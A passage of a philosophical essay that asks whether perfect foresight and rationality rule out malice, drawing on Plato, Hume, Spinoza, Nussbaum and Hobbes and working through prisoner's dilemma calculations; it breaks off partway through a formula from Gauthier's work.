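# Does perfect foresight rule out malice? Whether avoiding harm follows from rationality alone

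## The question: malice, foresight and rationality

Malice is the wish to harm someone for its own sake. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone with full understanding could still have that wish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the philosopher J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that anyone who truly knows the good will pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. If so, cruel people always lack some knowledge. In the eighteenth century, David Hume called reason the slave of the passions, meaning that it finds the means to what people want but does not determine what they want. The dispute is about practical reason, which Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe as the capacity to resolve by reflection what one is to do. In its purest form, the question is whether an idealised agent that foresees every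 consequence of everything it could do, and reasons without error, would ever hurt someone for no further purpose.

### A switch and a sleeping stranger

A stranger is asleep on a metal bench in an empty railway station. In the next room, an agent stands beside a switch that would send a current through the bench and cause the stranger a minute of severe pain. The stranger would wake, mistake the pain for a cramp and catch the morning train, so nobody would find out. The agent would neither gain nor lose anything by pressing the switch. The agent knows all of this beforehand, including exactly when the pain would stop.

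Hume described a milder case in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* of 1751 (Hume Texts Online). He asked whether a man out walking would tread as willingly on the gouty toes of someone he has no quarrel with as on the hard pavement, and thought the answer was obviously no. But the agent at the switch may have none of the walker's ordinary human sympathies. The question is whether foresight and rationality would be enough to keep it from doing harm without them.

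If the agent presses the switch, the harm is gratuitous, meaning that it serves no further aim of the agent's. The obvious explanation is malice, but indifference could also explain it. An agent that cared no more about the stranger's toes than about the pavement might press the switch or not, as idly as people tap on tables, and so might do gratuitous harm without wanting to.

Small changes to the story produce other kinds of harm. If the agent wants the cash box in the ticket office and presses the switch because the stranger's scream will draw the guard away, the harm is instrumental, a means to another end. If the agent presses the switch to turn on the heating, knowing that a wiring fault will also send current through the bench, the result is side-effect harm, which the agent foresees but wants neither as an end nor as a means. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine the pain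 removed and everything else unchanged. The thief would be just as satisfied if a bell distracted the guard, and the cold agent if the wiring were repaired, but a malicious agent would no longer have a reason to press the switch.

Ethicists have long distinguished harm caused as a means from harm caused as a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits an agent to cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, even when it would forbid causing the same harm as a means to that end. The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve; the other bombs a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Critics rightly complain that the line is hard to draw when a harm is very close to the means, but this has little bearing on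 malice, because neither pilot need want the deaths for their own sake. A surgeon who amputates a limb to save a life also causes an injury deliberately without wanting it for its own sake, and may regret it.

Disapproval is a poor guide to whether someone intended a harm. Joshua Knobe's experiments, covered in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, indicate that people are more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where a man is working may simply care absurdly much about the flower, but our disapproval tempts us to say that he meant to kill the man.

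Hume used the word "malice" more narrowly. In *Of malice and envy*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (Hume Texts Online), malice is joy in the sufferings of people who have done one no injury. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* contrast this with anger, which for Hume is a desire for the unhappiness of someone hated, whereas malice is directed at strangers. The wider definition counts both as malice. A man who wants his old enemy to suffer, and would want it even if nothing else came of it, wants harm as an end. An argument that perfect foresight excludes malice therefore has to cover him as well as the torturer of strangers.

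If such an argument succeeds, it establishes only a malice-free disposition, a settled tendency never to seek another's harm as an end. Harmlessness and kindness are different conclusions, and each needs its own argument. An agent who shocks the stranger to warm a room is free of malice but not harmless. An agent who leaves the switch alone because strangers do not interest it does no harm tonight, but it is not kind, since it would also read its newspaper while the stranger had a heart attack. Conversely, a kind dentist causes pain every working day, and a malicious agent who is afraid of the guard may never hurt anyone.

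### What the agent knows

Perfect foresight is knowledge of what would follow from each of the agent's options. It takes the form of conditionals, such as "if the agent presses, the stranger wakes in pain at a particular time" and "if the agent does not press, the stranger sleeps until the train comes." They also cover other people's choices, including whether the guard would investigate and what the stranger would tell a doctor.

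Whether anyone could have such knowledge of free choices is an old problem in the philosophy of religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* sets out an argument that Nelson Pike published in 1965. If a God who cannot be mistaken believed eighty years ago that Jones would mow his lawn tomorrow, it seems that Jones can do nothing about it and so will not mow freely. Some theists conclude that even God does not know future free actions. The question about malice sets this problem aside and is about what would follow if an agent did have such knowledge.

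Omniscience is usually defined as knowledge of every true proposition. Perfect foresight is much narrower, but people who speak loosely of an agent that "knows everything that would happen" often assume, without noticing, that it has two further kinds of knowledge.

If there are truths about which outcomes are good or bad, an omniscient being knows them, but an agent with perfect foresight might not. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention a natural way of dividing theoretical from practical reason, on which theoretical reason deals with what happens and why, and practical reason with what one ought to do. (They think a different division is arguably better, on which theoretical reason has its own norms for belief.) On the first division, the agent's forecast is theoretical. It could describe nerves, muscles and railway timetables in great detail without including the judgment that any outcome would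 be bad.

The other is knowledge of what an outcome feels like to those in it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski calls the perfect form of this "omnisubjectivity", a complete and accurate grasp of every conscious being's first-person point of view. She compares it to perfect empathy and argues that omniscience entails it. But perfect foresight is weaker than omniscience. The agent may never have been in pain, so it could know how long the pain would last, which nerves would fire and what the stranger would shout without knowing how the pain feels.

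### What "rational" might mean

"Rational" is the more treacherous word, because philosophers use it for several different achievements.

Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve whatever ends one has. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a person who has decided to stop smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps at all. By this standard, the agent at the switch errs only if it fails to choose good means to its ends.

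Coherence is a requirement on an agent's preferences as a whole. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, so that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the agent prefers pressing the switch to drinking tea, and drinking tea to doing nothing, it must prefer pressing the switch to doing nothing. These conditions restrict how preferences fit together, not what they are about.

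An example in Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality*, adapted from Stephen Darwall's 1983 book *Impartial Reason*, shows how little coherence may involve. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo's attitudes are incoherent, whatever one thinks of murder. It does not follow that Jo has a reason to use the cleaver. Many philosophers now think the requirement applies to the combination of attitudes, so Jo can satisfy it either by intending to use the cleaver or by giving up the murder, though coherence alone does not favour giving up the murder.

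Prudence means giving due weight to one's own future. Wallace and Kiesewetter distinguish an agent that serves the preferences it has now from one that serves all the preferences it will have over time. Suppose an agent would enjoy pressing the switch tonight but foresees bitterly regretting it next week. A prudent agent weighs that regret against tonight's enjoyment. If it foresees no regret or other bad consequence for itself, it has no prudential reason to hold back.

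Many who start from an agent's own desires would also discount any that depend on factual mistakes. Perfect foresight already rules out many of these desires, since an agent that knows what pressing would lead to cannot want to press out of a mistaken belief about the results. It is a much bigger step to discount a desire that the agent would keep even if it knew all the facts, because the desire is objectionable in itself. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that anyone who does this has left the Humean framework and is criticising ends.

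Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons to have some ends and not others. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a man who bets his life savings on a horse race. His beliefs and intentions may be perfectly consistent, but he is still ignoring strong reasons against the bet. John Broome describes Lois, who is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but nobody would call her irrational for missing a reason she cannot know about. Perfect foresight would remove that excuse, because Lois would see the illness coming, but it would not prevent every error about reasons. Kiesewetter and Worsnip also describe a baseball fan who has the evidence about today's game but overrates how strongly it favours her team. Similarly, an agent could foresee every consequence and give some of them the wrong weight.

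Some philosophers, including Broome, use "rational" to mean coherent, and say of the gambler only that he does what he ought not to do. Two people might therefore agree about everything in the agent's head and still disagree about whether to call the agent rational. Their disagreement is partly verbal, but the choice of meaning has consequences. Way (2012) observes in *Rationality, instrumental* that if instrumental rationality is the only kind of rationality in action, it seems that being moral is not always rational.

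### Three views about morality and motive

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If a realist is right that hurting the sleeping stranger for no reason is wrong, it would still be wrong even if everyone, including the stranger, approved of it. A realist can accept that someone might understand this truth without being moved by it.

Judgement internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation* credit the name to Darwall. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, by Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, starts from an everyday observation that if someone says eating meat is wrong but shows no inclination to avoid it, people doubt that she means it. Most internalists now accept that a stronger desire can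 outweigh the motivation, and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Their opponents, the externalists, think moral judgement motivates only when the agent also has a suitable desire, such as the desire to do what is right. The two sides disagree about the amoralist, who apparently judges sincerely that pressing the switch is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. Externalists think such a person could exist, while internalists reply that he is insincere, irrational or not competent with the word "wrong".

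Moral rationalism, in the sense that bears on malice, is the view that agents always have decisive reason to do what morality requires of them. (The name also covers a different view, that reason alone can discover moral truths.) Suppose someone tells an agent that pressing the switch is wrong, and the agent replies, "I dare say, but what is that to me?" A moral rationalist thinks the reply overlooks a decisive reason against pressing. Wallace and Kiesewetter treat the question of whether agents always have such a reason to act morally as a defining one for moral philosophy. The sceptics they describe include Humeans who think all reasons depend on the agent's own motives, and others who think an agent's reasons depend primarily on the agent's own good.

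### The derivation

With the terms in place, the argument from foresight to freedom from malice looks like this:

1. The agent knows everything that would follow from each option open to it.
2. The agent is rational.
3. A further premise.
4. So the agent never wants another's harm as an end.

The gap at the third line is there because premise 1 concerns what the agent knows and the conclusion concerns what it wants. If "rational" in premise 2 means instrumentally rational, coherent or prudent, nothing in the first two lines mentions harm to others at all. If it means substantively rational, the argument still needs the claim that there are decisive reasons against wanting harm as an end. Philosophers who think that foresight rules out malice fill the gap in different ways:

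- Everyone who acts is after something that seems good to them, so wanting another's harm for its own sake always rests on a mistake.
- Harming others always costs the agent more than it brings.
- An agent that takes its own ends to matter must, to be consistent, take other people's to matter too.
- Complete knowledge includes the knowledge that suffering is bad, and nobody can fully know this and still want suffering for its own sake.
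- Nobody who grasped another's pain exactly as the sufferer feels it could want that pain for its own sake.
- What morality forbids, every agent has decisive reason to avoid, and morality forbids seeking harm as an end.

Humeans deny that reason can supply any such premise. They think only a fact about what the agent happens to care about can fill the gap, such as the fellow-feeling that makes Hume's walker step around someone's gouty toes. Hume suspected that humans have enough fellow-feeling that pure, unprovoked malice perhaps never occurs in them. But he also described a creature with every such sentiment reversed, pleased by whatever causes misery, and he did not accuse it of faulty reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies a similar view to advanced AI, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

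## Malice as a mistake: Socrates, Spinoza and the aim at the good

The oldest way to fill the gap in the derivation is to treat malice as a mistake. Historians call this view Socratic intellectualism, after the Socrates of Plato's dialogues, who holds that people go wrong only through ignorance. He argues for it in several ways, and in each argument he at some point takes "bad" to mean "bad for the agent".

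### Bad for whom?

In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), a rich young man called Meno defines virtue as desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates asks whether anyone desires bad things. Meno thinks that some people do, either because they take the bad things for good or knowing quite well that they are bad. Socrates answers him in a few lines:

1. To desire a thing is to want to possess it.
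2. People who think a bad thing will benefit them do not know that it is bad. What they really desire is the good thing they take it to be.
3. People who know that a thing is bad know that it harms whoever has it, and so that it would harm them.
4. People are miserable in proportion to the harm they suffer, and nobody wants to be miserable.
5. So nobody desires bad things knowing them to be bad.

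The argument works for sour milk, which nobody wants to drink if he knows what it will do to his stomach. But its opening step limits it to things that people want for themselves. A poisoner wants her husband to have arsenic because she knows it harms whoever has it. The agent at the railway switch does not want to possess the stranger's pain. Meno accepts the step without hesitation, and from then on "bad" means bad for the person who desires it.

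The argument in Plato's *Protagoras*, from the same 1924 volume, has more to do with foresight. Most people think that someone can know what is best and still not do it, because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates complains that this makes knowledge a sort of slave, which any passion can drag about. He first establishes that when ordinary people call a pleasure bad, they mean that it leads to greater pains later, as drink leads to disease and poverty, or that it deprives them of greater pleasures. In the same way, they call surgery good because it leads to health. So "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and Socrates substitutes one for the other. "He did what he knew to be bad because pleasure overcame him" then becomes "he did what he knew to be bad because the good overcame him", which sounds absurd. Socrates can make sense of it only as accepting a larger evil in exchange for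 a smaller good, and he thinks people do that only when they misjudge the sizes.

Socrates thinks people misjudge pleasures and pains because nearer ones look bigger, just as nearby objects do. Suppose an evening's drinking brings a man three units of pleasure and the next morning brings him eight units of pain. While he is drinking, the pleasure may look like ten and the pain like two, so he orders another. An art of measurement that showed both at their true size would save him. Socrates concludes in the *Protagoras* that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is bad when he could have something better.

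An agent with perfect foresight has mastered this art, at least about consequences. But in Socrates' examples, the disease and the poverty fall on the person who is choosing, and his list of the good things that can come of present pain includes dominion over others. Nothing in the argument requires the agent to weigh the stranger's pain. If the agent enjoys screams and will never regret having caused one, accurate measurement favours pressing the switch.

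Plato may not have believed the premise about pleasure. Josh Wilburn argues that in the dialogue Plato attributes it to ordinary people and to the sophist Protagoras, whose position he wants to undermine. If so, the argument shows only what people who equate the good with pleasure must admit about their weakness of will.

### The wrongdoer as his own victim

Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, 1925) explicitly discusses harm to other people. Polus, a pupil of the orator Gorgias, envies tyrants because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates replies that tyrants do what they think fit but not what they wish. Patients who take medicine wish for health, not for the unpleasant treatment, and merchants who go to sea wish for wealth, not for the danger. Likewise, he says, people kill because they think it better for themselves, and nobody wishes to kill "as an act in itself".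 So a tyrant whose murders leave him worse off has not got what he wished for.

This comes close to denying that malice exists, since it makes all harm instrumental. Polus agrees, but Socrates has only generalised from medicine and sea voyages. A man who hates his brother may want him dead for its own sake, just as a patient wants health. A defender of Socrates might say that the man really wants the satisfaction, and kills to get it. One could test this by offering him a pill that gave him the same satisfaction and left his brother alive. Whether he took it would show if he wanted the death only as a means or for itself.

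Socrates still has to show that wrongdoing leaves the wrongdoer worse off, and he claims that it is the greatest evil. "Evil" here means harm to the agent, according to an editor's note to an online excerpt from Plato's *Gorgias*. Polus grants that injustice is immoral, but he does not think it harms the unjust man. As an example of a happy wrongdoer he gives Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle and his cousin. Archelaus then drowned his seven-year-old half-brother in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose.

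Socrates' reply also depends on Polus granting that doing wrong is fouler, or more shameful, than suffering it. He gets Polus to agree that one thing is fouler than another because it is more painful or more harmful. Doing wrong is plainly not more painful than suffering it, so it must be more harmful. But Socrates does not show that it is more harmful to the person who does it. When he explained why some bodies are beautiful, he mentioned the pleasure they give to people who look at them. By the same reasoning, a murder could be foul because it harms the victim or the city. Archelaus's crimes would then be very foul even if they did him no harm. Callicles, who speaks next, says that Polus admitted out of shame that doing wrong is fouler. He thinks it is fouler only by convention, and that by nature it is fouler to suffer wrong.

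Socrates also describes, apparently with some humour, how a malicious person could use his doctrine. If injustice is a disease of the soul and punishment cures it, someone who wants to injure an enemy should keep him out of court. He should help the enemy keep any stolen gold and, if possible, stay alive and wicked for ever. So a person could accept everything Socrates says about the harm that injustice does and use it to harm people more thoroughly. Plato could answer that the schemer would ruin his own soul as well. That would give him a powerful reason to stop scheming, but only a prudential one. He might stop for his own sake and still hope that his enemy's soul would decay.

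### Spinoza on hatred

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza also thought that understanding frees people from hatred, but he could not argue for it as Socrates had. In the *Ethics* (1677, in R. H. M. Elwes's translation), he holds that people judge things good because they desire them, not the other way round. An envious man, for example, delights most in another's misfortune and so calls it good. Spinoza therefore looks for the mistake in the hater's beliefs about causes.

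Spinoza defines hatred as sadness together with the idea of an external cause. (Elwes translates the word as "pain" where others use "sadness". It covers any change that leaves a person with less power to act.) Paul hates Peter, then, if he feels diminished and thinks of Peter as the cause. He will try to hurt or destroy Peter unless he fears that he would suffer more himself. Because his hatred includes an idea of what caused his sadness, it changes when that idea changes. If Paul discovers that something else caused his sadness, he stops hating Peter, and if he discovers that Peter was only one of several causes, he hates him less.

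Spinoza thinks that people hate one another so much because they believe that others act freely, which makes each person seem to be the sole cause of what he does. Suppose that a man's umbrella jabs a woman in the back on a crowded platform. She turns round furious, but most of her anger goes when she sees that a luggage trolley has just run into him. Spinoza holds that everyone is in this man's position, because everything happens by necessity, and that someone who properly understands this will find nothing worthy of hatred.

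Spinoza's propositions about causes do not quite establish this. They imply that hatred weakens when people see its object as one cause among many, but a cause that could not have acted otherwise is still a cause, so Paul might still hate Peter a little. Spinoza also doubts that truth can remove an emotion simply by being true. He notes that the sun still looks about two hundred feet away to people who know the real distance. In his account of human bondage, true knowledge of good and evil can restrain an emotion only if that knowledge is felt as a stronger emotion. He quotes Ovid's line about seeing the better path and following the worse. So even for Spinoza, an agent could know everything about the causes of Peter's behaviour and still hate him, if that knowledge stirred no emotion in the agent.

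Besides, some malice, including Hume's kind, involves no accusation. An agent that likes to hear strangers scream doesn't blame them for anything, so learning more about causes would give it nothing to revise. Spinoza believed that people catch one another's feelings. On his account, someone who sees a creature like himself in pain, and has no prior feeling about it, will feel pain too, and even joy at an enemy's injury is mixed with some sadness. This may well be true of human beings, but an agent that lacked this tendency would not be wrong about any fact.

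Spinoza has another argument, which does not depend on blame. In *Of Human Bondage*, the fourth part of the *Ethics*, he claims that hatred can never be good. The proof is only a couple of lines long. To hate a man is to try to destroy him, and that is bad. It is bad because of an earlier result, that whoever lives by reason desires for other people the good that he desires for himself. That result is the one that matters, and Spinoza reaches it roughly as follows:

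1. "Good" means whatever we certainly know to be useful to us.
2. Nothing is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason, because they share his nature, and things that share a nature are stronger together.
3. So a rational person wants other people to live by reason.
4. What people want, in so far as they live by reason, is to understand.
5. So a rational person wants for others the understanding that he wants for himself.

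For Spinoza, too, "good" means good for the agent, but he says so openly, and the good he has in mind, understanding, is one that people can share. When one person learns a proof, there is no less of it for anyone else. But if I want a throne or the last seat in a lifeboat, that gives me no reason to want you to have it. Spinoza grants that people led by their emotions often chase goods that only one of them can have. He thinks people led by reason do not, because he believes reason seeks only understanding. Someone who doubts that claim about reason can't reach his conclusion from his other premises.

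The argument also depends on the agent having a nature like ours. Spinoza admits that animals have feelings, but says that people may use them as they please because their nature is different from ours. An agent whose nature differed enough from ours could reason the same way about us. This would not make it malicious, since using someone is not the same as hating him. But the difference in nature would remove the premise from which Spinoza inferred that hatred is bad, and he limits that claim to hatred of human beings. He also can't appeal to compassion, because he thinks that pity is bad and useless in someone who lives by reason.

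### Payback

Martha Nussbaum's *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) makes a similar case without Spinoza's metaphysics. Anger usually includes a wish that the offender should suffer in return, and Nussbaum asks what the suffering is supposed to achieve. In her example, Angela is angry because someone has raped her close friend Rebecca. Angela may feel that the rapist's suffering would make up for what he did. Nussbaum calls this magical thinking, since nothing that happens to him will undo the rape. Or Angela may feel that he has lowered her status, and want to lower his in turn. Hurting him may well do that, but Nussbaum objects that Angela has become too concerned with rank and has made Rebecca's injury about herself. Nussbaum thinks a reasonable person will see that neither wish makes good sense and turn to the future, by helping Rebecca and trying to prevent other rapes.

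Perfect foresight would be very effective against the wish to make up for a loss. The agent could compare a future in which the rapist suffers with one in which he does not, and see that Rebecca is no better off in the first. If she is better off, perhaps because she sleeps more easily when he is in prison, then the harm to him is instrumental.

Foresight is no use against the wish for status. An agent that wants to humiliate a rival, and correctly foresees that its plan will succeed, has made no mistake about what will happen. Nussbaum needs the further claim that status is not worth caring about so much. I think most people would agree with her, but it is a claim about value. Retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, raise the same difficulty. Nussbaum suspects that many of them rely on an idea of cosmic balance that makes no more sense than Angela's. Perhaps they do,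 but someone can also think it good that a murderer suffers without expecting his suffering to repair anything.

### Stolen pears

Philosophers call the general thesis behind the Socratic view the guise of the good. It holds that people want things, and act intentionally, only when they see something good in what they want or do. The good need not be their own, as when a mother goes hungry so that her children can eat. In this form, the thesis escapes the objection to the *Meno*, but some people do seem to want bad things because they are bad.

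The most famous of them is Augustine, who describes in his *Confessions* how, at sixteen, he and some friends stripped a pear tree at night and threw most of the fruit to the pigs. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* emphasises how pointless the theft was. The boys knew stealing was wrong, and the pears were not tempting. Augustine says he loved the wrongdoing itself. But he does not seem to have cared whether the tree's owner was upset, so the story is better evidence of pointless wrongdoing than of malice.

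Michael Stocker's 1979 paper "Desiring the Bad" deals with cases closer to malice. Stocker argues that people can find something good without wanting it, and can also want something they don't find good. Someone who is depressed or exhausted may see that a thing is well worth having and feel no desire for it. People who are furious, jealous or humiliated often want to hurt somebody, and not always the person who upset them. He thinks they are attracted by the harm itself.

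In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), J. David Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. This picture assumes that desire aims at the good much as belief aims at the truth. Someone who realises that it is not raining stops believing that it is, or at least is making a mistake if he does not. Velleman thinks that desire works differently. A person in a self-destructive mood can want something because it is harmful, and would lose interest if it turned out to do him good. If people can want things because they seem bad or pointless, then desire does not aim at the good, and someone who desires a bad thing need not have made a mistake.

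Defenders of the guise of the good reply that even these people see something good in what they do. Augustine himself, looking back for what had attracted him, finds a feeble imitation of God's freedom in doing what was forbidden, and adds that he would never have done it alone. Elizabeth Anscombe gave a similar answer about Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who resolves that evil shall be his good. She suggested that the good he finds in it is that his will remains free and unsubmissive. Her remarks began an intense debate, as Oderberg (2015) notes in *All for the Good*. Velleman objects that her Satan is still a lover of the good at heart, and so is not a convincing Satan. *Is Satan a lover of the good?* similarly objects to turning perverse agents into secret admirers of the good, and proposes that they love only success in action. Roe Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of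 the good?*, argues against Velleman, drawing on Kierkegaard as well as Anscombe.

The dispute is hard to settle because a determined defender can nearly always find something that the perverse agent liked about what he did. The thief liked the freedom, and the jealous husband liked the release. But this uses "good" in a very weak sense, and the derivation needed a strong one. Suppose the agent at the switch finds the stranger's pain beautiful, or thinks it fitting that someone so peaceful should suffer. The pain then seems good to the agent, so in pursuing it the agent aims at an apparent good, as the thesis requires. The premise is therefore false if Stocker and Velleman are right, and even if the reply to them is right, the premise does not exclude malice.

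A defender could strengthen the thesis by saying that people aim at what really is good, that another's pain is not really good, and that an agent who made no mistakes would therefore not want it. This would rule out malice, but it requires that there be truths about what is good, and that the agent know them and want what is good. None of this is part of foreseeing consequences. The argument is also unavailable to anyone who agrees with Spinoza that things are good because people desire them, since there would then be no independent standard by which a malicious desire could be mistaken.

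### Malice with and without a false belief

Much malice can be explained as a mistake. A man might want his neighbour to suffer because he thinks she poisoned his dog, when in fact the dog drank antifreeze in his own garage. His mistake is about the past, which foresight does not strictly cover, but with perfect foresight he would know what a vet's test would find, and that would be enough to correct him. Where the past has left traces, an agent with perfect foresight can learn what they would show without having to examine them. It would also know whether revenge would make it feel better and, if not, could give up any revenge it wanted only for the relief.

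It is not always clear how much a real person's hostility depends on the belief. Some people apologise when they hear about the antifreeze. Others say they never liked the neighbour anyway, which suggests that the accusation was more an excuse than a cause. Experiments on spite and sadism give some idea of how often people hurt others without any grievance, but the mere possibility is a problem for the derivation. Correcting false beliefs would not change a sadist who has none, or an envious man who knows exactly how much better his rival is doing.

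Grief can produce the same desire in someone who is neither envious nor a sadist. A widower wants the driver who killed his wife to suffer. He knows that this will not bring her back or make the roads safer, and he does not expect to feel better afterwards. He may even accept, with Spinoza, that the driver could not have done otherwise. If he still wants the driver to suffer, more information about causes and consequences will not change his mind. Someone would have to convince him that the driver's suffering is not worth wanting.

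## Harm as a bad bargain: self-interest, repeated dealings and threats

Someone who cannot persuade the widower that the driver's suffering is not worth wanting might still persuade him that revenge would leave him worse off. He could go to prison, or the driver's brothers could retaliate. The prudential argument against harm generalizes this warning. According to the argument, hurting other people always leaves the agent worse off, so an agent that could foresee all the consequences would never do it.

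Nobody could defend that claim about the switch in the railway station, because in the story the agent loses nothing by doing harm. A defender has to say that such cases are very rare, and that a self-interested agent would do better not to look for them.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes gave the argument its classic form in 1651, in the chapter of *Leviathan* titled "Of Other Laws of Nature" (Standard Ebooks edition). He argues against a character he calls the Foole, who admits that people make agreements and that breaking them is unjust, but doubts that injustice is always unreasonable. The Foole asks why a man who has to look after his own survival and comfort shouldn't break his word when he would gain by it. He is thinking especially of a gain so large that the man would never need to fear anyone again, such as a crown. One of Hobbes's examples is an heir who kills his father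 to get one.

Hobbes replies that a choice is wise or foolish according to what the chooser could foresee. A man who does something likely to destroy him has chosen badly, even if luck saves him. Where no government keeps order, nobody can survive by his own strength or wit alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies, and lets it show, can join or stay in an alliance only if they misjudge him. He cannot count on that mistake, so his survival depends on luck. The usurper likewise has no good reason to expect success, and if he succeeds, he teaches others how to overthrow him.

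The Foole's crimes are means to an end, but Hobbes also discusses malice. His seventh law of nature forbids revenge unless it aims at some future good, such as reforming the offender or warning others. Hobbes says that someone who enjoys hurting an enemy with no such good in view is glorying "to no end", because an end is always something still to come. He calls this cruelty and says that it is contrary to reason. The widower could answer that the driver's suffering is still to come, and is the end he seeks. Hobbes's other argument is stronger. Hurting people for no reason tends to start wars, which are dangerous for everyone, including whoever started them. For the same reason, his eighth law forbids people to show hatred or contempt by word, deed, face or gesture, since most men would sooner risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. That law forbids only showing hatred, so a man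 who hated his neighbour but hid it would not break it.

In the same chapter, Hobbes distinguishes someone who is merely guiltless, because he has injured nobody, from someone who is just. He considers a man who avoids injuring others out of fear to be unjust still, because the apparent benefit to himself governs his will.

### Two fishermen and a feud

In Hobbes's account, a cheat loses his allies and then his life. Game theorists have studied a milder penalty, the end of cooperation, and can calculate when it is severe enough to deter cheating.

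Suppose two fishermen, Tom and Rosa, work the same bay, and each could rob the other's nets at night. The table shows what one night is worth to each of them, with Tom's figure first.

| | Rosa leaves Tom's nets alone | Rosa robs Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Tom leaves Rosa's nets alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tom robs Rosa** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by informing on the other, although both do worse if both inform than if neither does. If Tom and Rosa fish the bay for only one night, Tom gains by robbing Rosa whatever she does. He gets 5 instead of 3 if she is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if she robs him. Rosa can reason the same way, so they rob each other and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being honest.

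Now suppose that they fish there night after night, and that Rosa leaves Tom's nets alone until he robs her, and from then on robs him every night. Let *w* be the weight Tom gives to each night compared with the one before. It could stand for the chance that there will be another night at all, or for his impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that the mathematics is much the same either way. After his first robbery, the best Tom can do is to keep robbing Rosa while she robs him, which is worth 1 a night. So he is comparing two sums:

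- honesty every night: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- robbery tonight and a feud ever after: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Honesty is at least as good when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. If *w* is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 to Tom and robbery 14. If *w* is 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and robbery about 5.4. Tom faces the same choice every night while the peace lasts, so if robbery is not worth it tonight, it will not be worth it next week. The encyclopedia's everyday examples are that people are supposed to be more courteous in villages than in cities and to leave better tips in restaurants near home.

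Constant theft, like honesty, is a stable outcome. If Tom and Rosa each expect the other to steal every night whatever happens, each does best to steal too, however much they care about the future.

So far Tom has robbed Rosa only for the fish. Permanent retaliation deters him much less if he is malicious and also enjoys her loss. If each robbery gives him extra satisfaction worth *m*, a successful robbery is worth 5 + *m* and each night of the feud is worth 1 + *m*. By the same calculation, *w* must then be at least (2 + *m*)/4 for honesty to be his better choice. If *m* is 1, he has to weight the future at 0.75. If *m* is 2, a night of feuding is worth as much to him as a night of peace, and he has to weight the future at 1, which he can't do if he is impatient or mortal. If *m* is greater than 2, he would choose the feud over peace.

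### A character that others can read

Tom is still guiltless only in Hobbes's sense, since he leaves the nets alone because he would be worse off if he didn't. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) returns to the Foole's problem and tries to show that self-interest gives people a reason to become more trustworthy than Tom. Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for himself. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair arrangement even when she could gain by breaking it, if she expects the others to keep to it too, but she is willing to exploit people who would exploit her.

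Constrained maximisers can do better because people choose their partners partly by what they can tell about them. Gauthier calls people translucent because others can predict them fairly well but not perfectly. According to Sugden's *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Gauthier shows only that constrained maximisation is advantageous if people can read each other accurately enough and enough of them are already constrained maximisers.

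We can write that as a formula using the fishermen's payoffs. Suppose strangers meet in pairs, and each pair meets only once. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one fools her and robs her. In all other meetings, both sides steal and each get 1.

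A constrained maximiser therefore starts from 1. With probability *rp* she meets someone like herself and they recognise each other, which brings her 3 instead of 1. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* a cheat fools her, and she gets 0 instead of 1. Her expected payoff is 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1, and with probability *rq* he finds a victim and gets 5, so his expected payoff is 1 + 4*rq*. Hers is larger when

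*p*/*q* > (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*).

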